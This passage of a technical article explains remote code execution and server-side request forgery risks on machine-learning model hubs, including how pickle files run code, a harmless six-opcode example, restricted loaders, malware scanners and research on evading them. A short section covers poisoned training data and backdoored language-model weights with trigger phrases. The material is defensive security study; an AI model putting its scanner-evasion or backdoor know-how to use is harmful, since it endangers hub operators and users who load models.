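# Deserialisation and server-side request forgery vulnerabilities in machine-learning model hosting

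## Model hubs and the two kinds of flaw

A model hub is an online service that stores, previews and distributes the machine-learning models and datasets that its users upload. The largest is Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held about 2.1 million models in January 2026, with thousands more arriving each day. Anyone can open an account and upload files. The hub scans these files, builds previews of them and sometimes runs them, and for each of these jobs one of the hub's own programs has to open a file from a stranger.

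Model hubs are exposed to two kinds of vulnerability. The first is remote code execution, in which opening an uploaded file lets an attacker run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. The cause is usually unsafe deserialisation or template injection. In unsafe deserialisation, a program rebuilds objects from stored bytes that contain instructions as well as data. In template injection, a program evaluates untrusted text as a template. The second kind is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send a request, from its own position in the network, to an address the attacker chose. SSRF does not require the attacker to run any code.

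### The path of an upload

An upload first goes into a repository, a folder with a version history. The uploader proves who they are with an access token, a string that works like a password and carries a fixed set of permissions. Storage is probably the least exposed stage, because a program can store and return bytes without interpreting them. But some of those bytes are settings for other programs. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a dataset's owner can choose which files the preview shows by putting a configuration block at the top of the README file. This means a stranger writes part of the input to the hub's preview software.

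According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file for malware at each commit (a saved change to a repository), and a scan can take a few minutes. Cisco has committed to scanning all public files with an updated version of ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine. Hugging Face also runs picklescan and scanners from outside companies because, according to its *Third-party scanner*, some formats allow arbitrary code execution. The best known of these is pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format, whose files are instructions that the loader carries out.

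A scanner needs little more than read access to the files and permission to record a result. If the operator grants only that access, an attacker who broke into the scanner would gain less than at later stages. But the scan result only warns users, and does not by itself stop the hub's other programs from loading the file. In 2024, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found that Hugging Face still ran pickle models that its own scanning had marked as dangerous.

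If the upload is a dataset, a background process called a preview worker opens it, even if nobody visits the dataset's page. According to the *Developer guide* to Hugging Face's dataset viewer, the hub notifies the viewer whenever a user creates or changes a dataset, and the viewer queues a job. A worker then picks up the job, processes the files and saves the result in a database. One job reads the first 100 rows. Another downloads the whole dataset, converts it to Parquet, a table format, and publishes the converted files on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure*.

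These workers run in containers. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and keeps it partly separate from other programs on the same machine. Hugging Face runs the containers with Kubernetes, which groups them into pods and spreads the pods over a cluster. A cluster is a set of machines, called nodes, that Kubernetes manages as one.

Programs of this sort usually get their passwords and keys through environment variables, which are named settings that a process receives when it starts and that any code inside the process can read. Hugging Face's public configuration notes for the viewer list variables for a token that reads gated datasets (those whose owners restrict access), the database's address, a secret key for Amazon's S3 storage and a private key for signing download links. All the credentials listed belong to the hub, not the uploader. Several of the variables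 are empty by default, and the notes cover web services as well as workers, so they do not show which of these any one production worker held.

Unlike a dataset, a model may go to a model server if the hub offers to run it. The server loads the file into memory with a machine-learning library such as PyTorch and then answers users' queries. Wiz researchers tested this step by uploading a private model that they had altered to run code on loading. They queried it through Hugging Face's hosted service and found their code running in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster. From the pod they could reach the metadata service, an internal address that provides information about a cloud machine and often temporary credentials. They obtained the node's identity from this service and used it to get secrets from the cluster. The credentials within reach again belonged to the hub, and they gave access to more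 than the single pod. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to mitigate the problem.

Some companies also put a package proxy between the hub and their staff. It fetches packages from public registries on behalf of internal users and caches them. JFrog's *Set Up Remote Hugging Face Repositories* describes how to use Artifactory as a caching proxy for the Hugging Face Hub. To fetch private models as well, the administrator creates a read token at Hugging Face and enters it in the proxy's settings, as described in JFrog's *Resolve Hugging Face Models From Private Repositories*. For other registries, Artifactory can store a user name and password, according to JFrog's *Remote Repositories*. These credentials belong to the company. The proxy does not need to load a model, only to read enough of a registry's listings to find what to fetch. Code execution through a model file is therefore less of a worry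 here than request forgery, since the proxy's job is to send requests for other people from inside the company's network.

The same proxies can carry packages for infrastructure as code, the practice of describing servers and networks in files that a tool such as Terraform turns into real resources. One flaw in that part of Artifactory has the identifier CVE-2026-65924. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. Its record usually includes a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows, though the score may be added after the flaw is announced. On 27 July 2026, *CVE-2026-65924 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), listed the flaw as SSRF with no score yet from the NVD's own analysts.

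Last, the file reaches the user's own machine, where the same kind of library opens it with access to whatever files, cloud tokens and keys the user's account can read. Some models also come with their own Python code, and Siddiq and colleagues point out that if the user agrees to trust it, the code runs with the same privileges as any other local Python program. Exposure to unsafe formats is also common. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Pickleball* that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle models in March 2025.

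### Three weakness classes

The standard names for these flaws come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A CWE number identifies a type of flaw, whereas a CVE number identifies one such flaw in a particular product.

Serialisation turns a program's objects into bytes to store or send them, and deserialisation rebuilds the objects from those bytes. MITRE's *CWE-502* defines the flaw as deserialising untrusted data "without sufficiently ensuring that the resulting data will be valid". A bad file might only change a value that the program assumed was safe, or put the program into an endless loop. But if the bytes can also name classes to create and functions to call, as they can in pickle, a bad file can run code.

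Template injection falls under CWE-1336. A template engine fills the gaps in a prepared text, and many engines, including Jinja2, which is common in Python software, also evaluate small expressions inside the gaps. Injection occurs when a stranger's text becomes part of the template instead of a value inserted into it. MITRE's *CWE-1336* describes a harmless test, which is to insert an expression for seven times seven and check whether the output is 49. If it is, the engine is evaluating the stranger's text, and a more powerful expression may run commands. MITRE's recorded cases include software for a language-model library that built prompts from a template without a sandbox to restrict what the template could do.

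Server-side request forgery (SSRF, CWE-918) occurs when a server fetches a web address supplied by someone else without checking well enough that the request is going where it should. MITRE's *CWE-918* explains that the request may pass a firewall that would have stopped the attacker, because it comes from the server. The attacker can also use the server to probe other machines on the internal network. Some types of address point to files on the server itself. MITRE's listed cases include a language-model toolkit that would fetch images from arbitrary addresses.

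These flaws did not begin with machine learning. MITRE has listed deserialisation of untrusted data (CWE-502) since 2006 and server-side request forgery (CWE-918) since 2013, and it now rates both as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning software. Its 2025 entry for template injection lists the prevalence as undetermined.

In all three classes, an outsider's input directs a program that the hub trusts. The program acts on that input with its own permissions, which, unlike the outsider's, include access to the hub's database and internal addresses.

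The two kinds of flaw give an attacker different access. MITRE files deserialisation and template injection under headings about the control of code, and SSRF under "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary". Code on a worker can read that worker's files and environment variables and open connections wherever the worker can. A forged request only lets the attacker send requests from the server's place in the network, sometimes without seeing the reply. That is usually less access, but on a cloud machine one request to the metadata service may return credentials, and MITRE lists unauthorised code execution among the possible consequences of SSRF. At the point of entry, unsafe loading calls for a loader that refuses unexpected functions, and request forgery calls for a check on where requests go. Limiting what a worker can reach over the network helps against both.

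### Who is harmed

The same malicious file can have three different victims, and a defence that protects one of them may do nothing for the others.

The person who downloads a model is the obvious victim. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker might spread such a model by adding harmful code to a copy of a good model and publishing it as an improved version, or by hijacking a trusted maintainer's account. They also consider tampering in a mirror or cache, in which case a company's own proxy could pass the harmful version to its staff. Users can reduce some of this risk themselves by choosing a safer format or a stricter loader.

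A malicious file can compromise a hub that processes it even if nobody downloads it, so users cannot prevent such an attack by being careful. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing workers in July 2026, and the intruder then took cloud and cluster credentials.

A hub's other customers are also at risk when they share infrastructure with an attacker. Wiz concluded that its route through the model server could have given an attacker access to other customers' private models. When the researchers separately tested the service where customers host small applications, they found that they could overwrite other customers' container images (the stored packages from which containers start) in a shared internal registry. Customers could be exposed in this way without uploading or downloading anything malicious,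 because their safety depended on how well the hub kept its customers apart.

### Poisoned data and backdoored weights

Discussions of model hubs often include two further threats that work differently. An attacker can poison a training dataset with examples that teach a model something false or harmful. An attacker can also train a backdoor into a model's weights, the large tables of numbers that make up its core, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. In both cases the loading software works correctly and runs none of the attacker's code. The harm comes later, from the model's behaviour. A file format that cannot run code therefore does not protect against a backdoor, and a file with sound weights can still contain code that takes over the machine loading it.

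Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction between malware in model files and backdoors. It treats malware as a matter for ordinary security practice, with malware scanners as a first line of defence. For backdoors, Microsoft built a separate scanner, which runs the model, extracts text the model has memorised from its training and searches that text for likely triggers. Microsoft tested the scanner on language models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false alarms, though the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

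## Why loading a pickle file can run code

The instructions in a pickle file can import a function by name and call it. Whoever writes the file picks the function. Loading a stranger's pickle with Python's ordinary loader therefore lets that stranger run code on the machine that loads it.

### The pickle machine

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine is the part of the loader that reads the instructions. Each instruction is a one-byte opcode, sometimes followed by an argument such as a number or a piece of text. The machine runs each opcode once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP.

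While it runs, the machine keeps objects in two places. One is the stack, a pile where the machine adds and removes objects at the top. To build a list of three numbers, for example, it can put a marker on the stack, then the three numbers, and then run an opcode that replaces the marker and everything above it with a list of those numbers. When the machine reaches STOP, it returns the object on top of the stack.

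The machine also keeps objects in the memo, a numbered store for those that the file will need again. Suppose two layers of a neural network share one table of weights. The machine builds the table once, saves it in the memo under a number, and fetches it by that number for the second layer. Without the memo, the rebuilt network would have two tables, and a change to one would no longer affect the other.

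Pickle has specific opcodes for numbers, text and lists. But most objects in a machine-learning program belong to classes from libraries, and pickle cannot have an opcode for every class, so it uses general opcodes for these objects. GLOBAL is followed by the names of a module and a class or function inside it. The machine imports the module if necessary and puts the class or function on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result on the stack.

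Several other opcodes do similar jobs. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky ones into those that import something, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. Altering an object is risky because it can belong to the Python program loading the model, not just to the model itself.

### A pickle that prints one word

The six opcodes below form a pickle whose only effect is to print the word "hello". They follow the same pattern as an example in *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules*, where the pickle lists the contents of a folder.

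| Step | Opcode and argument | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL, `builtins print` | Imports Python's `print` function | `print` |
| 2 | MARK | Adds a marker | `print`, marker |
| 3 | STRING, `'hello'` | Adds the text | `print`, marker, `'hello'` |
| 4 | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a tuple (a fixed list of values) and drops the marker | `print`, `('hello',)` |
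| 5 | REDUCE | Calls `print` with the tuple as its arguments | `None` |
| 6 | STOP | Takes off the top object and returns it | empty |

The word appears on the screen at step 5. The load returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because that is what `print` returns. The loader raises no error because every step was valid. This pickle never uses the memo.

The example uses pickle's oldest version, which is plain text. Newer versions are binary, but they import and call functions in the same way.

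The machine has no special rule for `print`. The same six steps call a different function if the name at step 1 and the text at step 3 are changed. The Python documentation's *pickle* page gives a harmless example, a pickle that passes the operating system a command to print "hello world". The Python module pickletools lists the opcodes in a suspicious file without running them.

### How a class tells the loader what to call

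Pickle normally writes the opcodes when a program saves an object. The object's class can specify which function goes into the file through a method (a function attached to a class) named `__reduce__`.

According to the Python documentation, `__reduce__` usually returns a tuple of two to six items. The first is a function or class to call, and the second is a tuple of arguments for it. The rest are optional and include the object's saved state and entries to put back into a list or dictionary. Pickle turns the first two items into the pattern from the table, which imports the function or class, puts the arguments on the stack, and makes the call.

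Programmers can have good reasons to write a class this way. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a class for tensors (arrays of numbers). Its `__reduce__` returns a function for reading weights and the name of the file that holds them. On loading, the machine calls that function with that file name and gets a tensor back. The documentation gives another example, a text reader that reopens its file on loading and moves to the line where it had stopped. So pickle's designers meant loading to do things like open files.

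An attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` returns some other function. The victim does not need a copy of this class, because the saved file contains only the function's name and its arguments. Pickle always stores functions by name, without their code.

This means that the function must already exist on the victim's machine. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 84 malicious models collected by Kellas and colleagues. Five did nothing harmful until Ali and Case installed packages that their test machines lacked. But an attacker can easily avoid this problem, because every Python installation includes functions that run operating-system commands and functions that execute text as Python code. With one of the latter, the attacker can put a whole program in the argument.

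### Why a later check comes too late

With pickle, harm can occur before a program is able to check that the loaded object is, say, a model with the right layers. The machine calls functions as part of building the object, so they run before there is a finished object to check. In the example above, a program that expected a model would reject `None`, but only after the word had appeared on the screen.

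A check on the loaded object may pass even when the file has run injected code. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) took model files from popular Hugging Face repositories and inserted a harmless call ahead of the original model. The call created a small text file. It ran in 8,190 of the 8,604 pickle-based files (95%), and most of the failures came from missing libraries. Because the original model ends up on top of the stack, a user who loads such a file should still get the model they wanted.

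A check only helps if it runs before the call. It can verify the file against a trusted signature, scan the opcodes without running them, or block a name when the unpickler tries to import it.

A file that loads without visible problems is not necessarily safe. In 2026 Ali and Case found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, of which 22 took effect during loading and 19 only when someone used the model. Some pickles return an object that looks ordinary but runs the attacker's code when the program first calls it.

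### How model files came to be pickles

Pickle comes with Python, the language most people use for machine-learning models, and can save nearly any Python object. Kellas and colleagues attribute its spread to this ease of use and to its adoption by popular libraries such as PyTorch. PyTorch's `torch.save` function writes a pickle inside a ZIP archive, and `torch.load` opens the archive and runs the pickle.

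A PyTorch checkpoint, a saved copy of a model often made partway through training, can contain the model's structure, the state of the training process and any objects the developer added, as well as the weights. Pickle can save all of these without the developer having to define a format first, whereas the safetensors format holds little besides arrays of numbers. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default blocked functions outside a short list, but a developer can turn this restriction off.

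Other formats share this behaviour. Joblib, which is often used with scikit-learn, extends pickle, as does Dill, and NumPy's array files can contain pickled objects. A user may not notice that a file uses pickle, because the file name often ends in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.ckpt`.

Kellas and colleagues found that developers who convert a model to safetensors, a safer format, often leave the pickle version in the repository. They also found that some modified copies of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 included an extra pickle file recording the training settings, even though the makers of the original models had released them as safetensors.

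### How common pickle is on hubs

The published figures range from 9% to 59%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

The 59% comes from Casey and colleagues. They examined the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face as of 18 March 2024 and identified the format of each model file from its bytes. Of 22,834 files, 13,466 were in formats they considered unsafe. These included ONNX files, although the attack on those worked only if the victim also ran some text from the file by hand. They also included all NumPy files, whether or not they contained pickled objects. By the researchers' detailed counts, about 38% of files were saved with pickle, PyTorch or Joblib.

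Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained at least one pickle model, judging by file extensions. This includes repositories that also had a safetensors copy. Repositories with any pickle model had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. Those with only pickle models had more than 400 million, which is probably the better guide to how many people had no safer choice.

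Qin and colleagues report the newest and lowest figure. They looked at 10,023 repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found that 929 (9.3%) contained pickle. They also started from file extensions, but then checked whether the files were pickle. They counted a file as pickle if Hugging Face's pickle scanner had produced a valid result for it, and tested nearly all the rest themselves, for instance by loading them in an isolated container.

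The earlier study, which found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories, counted repositories of every age, while the later one, which found it in 9.3%, counted only new ones. The difference therefore does not measure a decline over the year or so between them. The earlier study's use of file extensions probably explains little of the gap, since only 580 of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected of needing pickle turned out not to need it. The most likely explanation is that most people who publish a popular model today avoid pickle, while many older pickle models remain in use.

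Qin and colleagues counted 9,544 pickle files even among the new repositories. The files' publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month, so a hub can't treat every pickle upload as an attack.

### What people have uploaded

Counts of malicious models usually include both malware and many files that researchers or curious users made to test whether harmless code would run.

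The best-known count is from early 2024, in JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. According to l33tdawg (2024), who reposted Ars Technica's coverage, JFrog found roughly 100 models that performed hidden and unwanted actions when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, but JFrog described 10 as "truly malicious", and one of the models opened a reverse shell.

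Casey and colleagues found a similar mixture that year when they traced what 12,973 models did on loading. They judged 14 malicious. Nine contained identical code that opened a backdoor to an outside address. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed a taunt. Two of the three that opened a browser had a code comment about being "extra sneaky", which the researchers took as a sign that someone was experimenting.

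The totals have since grown. JFrog (2026) reported nearly 500 malicious models on Hugging Face, and *The Hidden Costs of AI at Scale*, CIO Influence's reprint of the company's announcement, gives the exact number as 495. The hub was also growing quickly, with 1.4 million new models in 2025 by JFrog's (2026) count. The total of 495 is hard to interpret without the split between tests and malware that JFrog gave in 2024.

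Ali and Case ran 105,000 models that users had uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and monitored the system calls each one made. They classed 41 as malicious, but only two as real-world malware. All 41 were in formats that build on pickle or can contain it. In a continued run up to 19 August, they scanned 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which were real-world malware. They also tested 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, two other hubs, and found nothing malicious.

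All four pieces of malware posed as something ordinary or started a command shell as soon as the victim loaded them, and most did both:

- One claimed to be a Qwen2 model, which should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights. The file was 10.2 kilobytes and opened a reverse shell.
- One imitated a small add-on for an existing model. It collected details of the machine, including its environment variables, and sent them to outside addresses.
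- One posed as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and started command shells.
- One posed as a Llama model, took credentials from the record of commands that the user had typed, and opened a reverse shell.

The fake Qwen2 model had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times when Ali and Case detected it. None of the hub's scanners had flagged it. The fake MiniLM was downloaded 126 times within an hour of its upload. These download counts don't measure the number of victims, because an automated build system can fetch the same package thousands of times a day, as JFrog points out, and some of the downloads presumably came from other people's scanners.

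The older collections also contain many tests. Of the 84 files in the collection from Kellas and colleagues, 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face. When Ali and Case ran them all, 16 only printed text, four wrote a harmless file, and one had no hidden code. JFrog also describes a benign test model that was labelled "Unsafe" despite its explicit file name.

So real malware seems to be rare, at about one upload in 50,000 in the spring 2026 sample. That is probably an underestimate, because Ali and Case could only see what a model did on their own Linux machines. They would have missed code that waits for a certain date or only works on Windows. The low rate is also less reassuring for a hub than for a single user, because a hub opens nearly every file uploaded to it, and one bad file can be enough to do harm.

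The difference between a test and malware matters for judging how many people are attacking hubs, but much less for designing a loader, because a pickle that prints a word and one that opens a reverse shell can use the same opcodes in the same order. A loader that allows the first only because it is harmless has no general way to stop the second.

### Pickle that arrives over a network

The Python documentation mentions that a program can send a pickle across a network as well as save it to a file, and the loading function accepts bytes from any source.

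This matters for model servers, also called inference servers. A large model may need several processes or machines that pass Python objects to each other, and pickle makes that easy. But if a server listens on a network socket (an endpoint for connections) and unpickles whatever arrives, anyone who can reach the socket can run code on the server. The attacker doesn't need a hub account or a user who downloads a malicious model, and scanning uploads doesn't help because the attack doesn't involve one.

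In 2025 the security company Oligo described a family of such flaws called ShadowMQ, after the messaging library ZeroMQ. The library's Python version has a convenience function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Meta's Llama Stack used this function on a socket that others could reach (CVE-2024-50050). Oligo then found nearly the same code in other inference projects, partly because developers had copied it from one to another. Meta fixed its version by replacing pickle with JSON, a plain text data format.

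When a program has to keep using pickle between its own parts, the Python documentation suggests signing the data with HMAC. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key. Before unpickling, the receiver must recompute the code and drop the message if the two differ. This works between two servers that belong to the same company, since a stranger does not have the key. It does not solve the problem of uploads, because a hub accepts files from strangers on purpose and a valid signature would only prove which stranger had sent the file.

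### A bug or a small programming language?

Python's developers do not treat pickle's ability to run code as a bug, and in Python 2.3, released in 2003, they removed checks that had limited it. Up to Python 2.2, the REDUCE opcode could call an ordinary function only if someone had marked it as safe. In source code comments, the developers explained that nobody had done enough security analysis to promise that untrusted pickles were safe, and that no use of pickle justified the work. The documentation now opens with a warning: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

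Model hubs might well make it worthwhile to patch pickle now, but doing so would be harder than it once was. Python's developers promise never to change what an opcode does, so that old pickles stay readable. If the loader could not import and call functions, it could no longer open most saved PyTorch models.

Pickle is better described as a small programming language, though a very limited one. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. According to the source comments, it also has no function calls, which presumably means that a pickle cannot define its own functions, since REDUCE calls Python's. Nearly all of the danger comes from the Python functions a pickle can name, because without imports it could build little more than numbers, text, lists and dictionaries.

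In many of these cases, the bug is in the program that opens a stranger's pickle with the unrestricted loader. Such a bug can get a CVE and a fix, as one did in Llama Stack. One fix is to stop using pickle. Another is to keep it but restrict what it can import. The unpickler looks up every class and function through a single method, `find_class`, which a program can override to check each name against an allowlist. The example in the Python documentation permits five simple built-in types and refuses everything else, including `eval`, which evaluates text as code. If `eval` were on the list, an attacker could use it to reach everything the list leaves out.

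## Restricted loading and malware scanning of pickle files

A program that has to accept pickle files from strangers can use a restricted loader or a malware scanner. A restricted loader lets a file call only listed functions and classes, so it blocks unlisted calls even if nobody has recognised the file as malicious, but it also rejects some harmless files. A malware scanner inspects the file before it is loaded and reports any signs of an attack, and somebody then has to decide whether to load it.

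### PyTorch's restricted loader

Most model users will encounter restricted loading through PyTorch's `weights_only` option, which was added in version 1.13, in November 2022. The option is meant for loading a state dict, a dictionary that holds a model's weights under the names of its layers. PyTorch recommends saving a state dict instead of the whole model object, and rebuilding a state dict takes only a few functions.

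With the option on, PyTorch replaces Python's pickle loader with its own stricter version. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, when a file names a function, this loader looks the name up in a fixed table instead of importing it. The table contains PyTorch's array types, the functions that rebuild arrays, and a few other classes such as Python's ordered dictionary. If a name is missing from the table, loading stops with an error before the function can run. The loader also restricts the opcodes that alter objects. For example, a file can append items only to a list.

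The option was off by default for two years. PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025. mikaylagawarecki's announcement of the change, *BC-Breaking Change*, illustrated the danger of ordinary loading with a case in which a ByteDance intern had attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting code into model checkpoints.

The new default broke some existing programs. Files that contain a whole model object now fail to load, and files with NumPy arrays or customised tensors often need extra permissions. The error message, which PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* reproduces, gives the user two options. They can turn the restriction off, which restores ordinary pickle with all its risks, or add the missing function to the allowlist. PyTorch advises the first only if the user trusts the file's source, and the second only if they trust the function. The second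 option is much narrower, but the user has to judge whether a file from an unknown source could misuse a function they may not recognise.

An operator can also set an environment variable that forces the restriction on for every call to PyTorch's loader, overriding any library code that turns it off. That seems useful for a hub, whose workers run a lot of third-party library code.

To measure how often the restriction blocks models, Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function outside PyTorch's default list. Those 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the restriction off for their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this inside its own loading function, so its users lose the protection without choosing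 to.

### Two flaws in the restricted loader

A serious flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader became public in April 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a model file could run commands even with `weights_only` on. PyTorch's documentation had treated the option as safe, according to the original advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, so the flaw exposed people who had followed that advice. The fix appears to stop the restricted loader from passing some files to a different PyTorch loader. It was released in version 2.6.0, nearly three months before the CVE became public, so anyone who had upgraded promptly was protected.

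The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public on 27 January 2026 with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). A malicious checkpoint could corrupt the memory of the program loading it and potentially lead to code execution. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) attributes the flaw to the loader not properly checking that certain opcodes were acting on the right type of object, or that the stated size of an array matched the data in the file. Version 2.10.0 fixed both mistakes.

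The first flaw apparently bypassed the allowlist and the second was in the code that enforces it, so neither seems to have come from a dangerous function on the list. Even a well-chosen allowlist can fail in this way, so a hub that relies on one has to keep PyTorch up to date. PyTorch now warns that the option does not prevent denial of service and that memory corruption may still be possible, sometimes only when other code later uses the loaded object. It therefore makes sense to isolate the process that loads the file as well.

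### PickleBall: a policy for each library

PyTorch's loader has one default allowlist for all users. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to give each library its own. They reasoned that a benign file needs only the functions that rebuild one kind of model, and that these can be identified from the library's source code. PickleBall analyses that code without running it and produces a policy with a list of names a file may import and a shorter list of functions it may call.

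The analysis works as follows:

1. It starts with the class of model that the library is supposed to load.
2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, the function which that method returns goes on both lists. The types of the function's arguments join a queue for analysis.
3. If the class has no such method, the class itself goes on the import list. Its subclasses and the types of its attributes join the queue.
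4. The analysis takes the next class from the queue and repeats these steps until the queue is empty. No class can join the queue twice, so the process always ends.

For flair, this produced a policy with 1,186 permitted imports but only 62 permitted calls.

Python lets a program add almost anything to an object at run time, so a policy drawn from source code will sometimes leave out a class that harmless models contain. PickleBall therefore replaces each unlisted import with a placeholder that does nothing, and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Twelve flair models loaded this way because the missing objects were only records of how the models had been trained.

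Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 benign models from 16 libraries. For each library, they wrote a small program that loaded a model and gave it one task. They counted a benign model as a success only if it gave the same result as with ordinary loading. They also ran two scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader on the same files.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files stopped or flagged (of 84) | Good files refused or flagged (of 252) |
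|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Checks function names against a denylist | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and checks its system calls against a denylist | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | One allowlist | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall blocked every malicious file and loaded 201 of the benign ones (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for PyTorch's loader. All of this advantage came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO, which is used for image recognition. PyTorch's loader opened none of their 95 models, and PickleBall opened 46. PyTorch's loader did slightly better on the other 12 libraries because PickleBall failed on two models that load another pickle while running. Whether PickleBall is worth using therefore depends a good deal on which libraries someone uses. Most of the models it failed to load were YOLO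 models that used inconsistent names for the same classes, which an engineer could probably fix.

PickleBall blocked every malicious file, which is encouraging, but the files' makers weren't trying to defeat it, and the files called functions that no sensible policy would allow. A more careful attacker could try to do harm using only permitted functions, by calling them in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or PyTorch's loader, but leave open whether one is possible.

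PickleBall causes little delay. Creating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it added 1.75% to the median loading time. Setup is harder, because the researchers had to edit some libraries by hand before the analysis would work, usually by a few lines but sometimes by up to 100. PickleBall must also be told in advance what class of model a file should contain. A user following a model's instructions knows this, but a hub that receives files from thousands of strangers would have to rely on the uploader's description or try to work it out.

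### What scanners look for

Most pickle scanners read a file's opcodes without running them and list the functions that the file imports. A denylist scanner, such as the open-source versions of PickleScan and ModelScan, flags functions known to be dangerous. An allowlist scanner, such as Fickling, flags anything not known to be safe. A learned scanner uses a classifier trained on examples of benign and malicious files.

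Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan combines an allowlist and a denylist. If a function is on neither, the website shows a warning and leaves the decision to the user. Kellas and colleagues describe a flair model with over a million downloads that carried such a warning. To establish that it was harmless, they read its operations and then the library's source code, which very few users are likely to do.

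Lists of names also produce false alarms because they don't distinguish harmful uses of a function from harmless ones. Attackers can use Python's `getattr`, which fetches an attribute of an object by name, but the popular Transformers library also uses it in the files where it saves training settings. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) estimate that about 98% of the files Hugging Face marked as unsafe were wrongly flagged.

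### The broken pickles of February 2025

Whichever list it uses, a scanner has to read a file the same way the loader does. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanners read differently from the loader. Each contained a pickle that began by opening a reverse shell and was damaged shortly after that. The scanners had not marked either model as unsafe.

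The pickle machine runs each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the whole file is valid, so the attacker's code had already run by the time the loader reached the damaged part and failed. PickleScan instead validated the file before looking for dangerous functions. When validation failed, it reported an error without scanning for those functions.

ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless test. The researchers made a pickle that wrote a line of text to a new file, then made a copy with a small fault near the end. PickleScan gave a security warning for the original but only an error for the copy. When they loaded the damaged copy, Python also reported an error, but the pickle had still created the text file.

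The two models were also compressed in a format that PyTorch's loader does not open by default, so a victim could not have loaded them in the usual way. ReversingLabs thought this format was the likely reason PickleScan had missed them. The ReversingLabs engineer Karlo Zanki said in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* that the models looked more like a trial of a new technique than an active attack.

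ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and fixed this gap by changing PickleScan to identify dangerous functions in broken files. A hub should treat any file that its scanner could not finish reading as unscanned rather than clean.

### Systematic searches for gaps

The broken pickles were found by chance, but Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched systematically for gaps in four scanners. They first traced the code of machine-learning libraries from each public loading function to the point where it calls pickle. They found 22 routes in five libraries or families of libraries, including NumPy, PyTorch and Keras. Many of the routes unpack an archive or decompress data, and a scanner that does not do the same will miss the pickle inside. Nineteen of the routes were not covered by any of the scanners.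 The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, seven of which worked on all four.

Liu and colleagues then searched for functions with ordinary names that can be made to run an attacker's code. Their system analysed how data moves through a library, used a language model to write test files, and ran those files to see whether they worked. It found 133 such functions in Python's own modules and in common packages. Nearly all of them got past most of the scanners, and even the best scanner missed 89%. The team reported its findings to the vendors and received a $6,000 bounty.

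*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) later tested 57 files based on these functions against newer tools. The open-source PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none. Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader stopped all 57, and neither needed the functions to be added to a list first.

Pradhan and colleagues also developed three attacks of their own, which they published in July 2026. In all three the victim has to fetch something besides the model:

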